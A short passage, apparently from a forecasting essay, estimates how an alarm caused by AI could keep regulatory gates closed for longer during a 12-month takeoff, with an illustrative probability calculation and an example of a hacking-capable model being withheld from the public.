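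The estimate changes most if AI itself causes the alarm, because officials may then keep a gate closed or add a new one. If an alarm has a 30% chance of keeping a gate closed for all of a 12-month takeoff, and the gate otherwise opens after six weeks, it would be closed for an expected 38% of the takeoff (0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.12). That is about three times the 12% expected without an alarm. The 30% is only illustrative, and a full year may be too long, since the June 2026 controls on Anthropic's models lasted 18 days, or 5% of a 12-month takeoff.

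An alarm could also tighten some gates and loosen others. If a model turned out to be dangerously good at hacking, officials might keep it from the public while the military tried to buy it faster.
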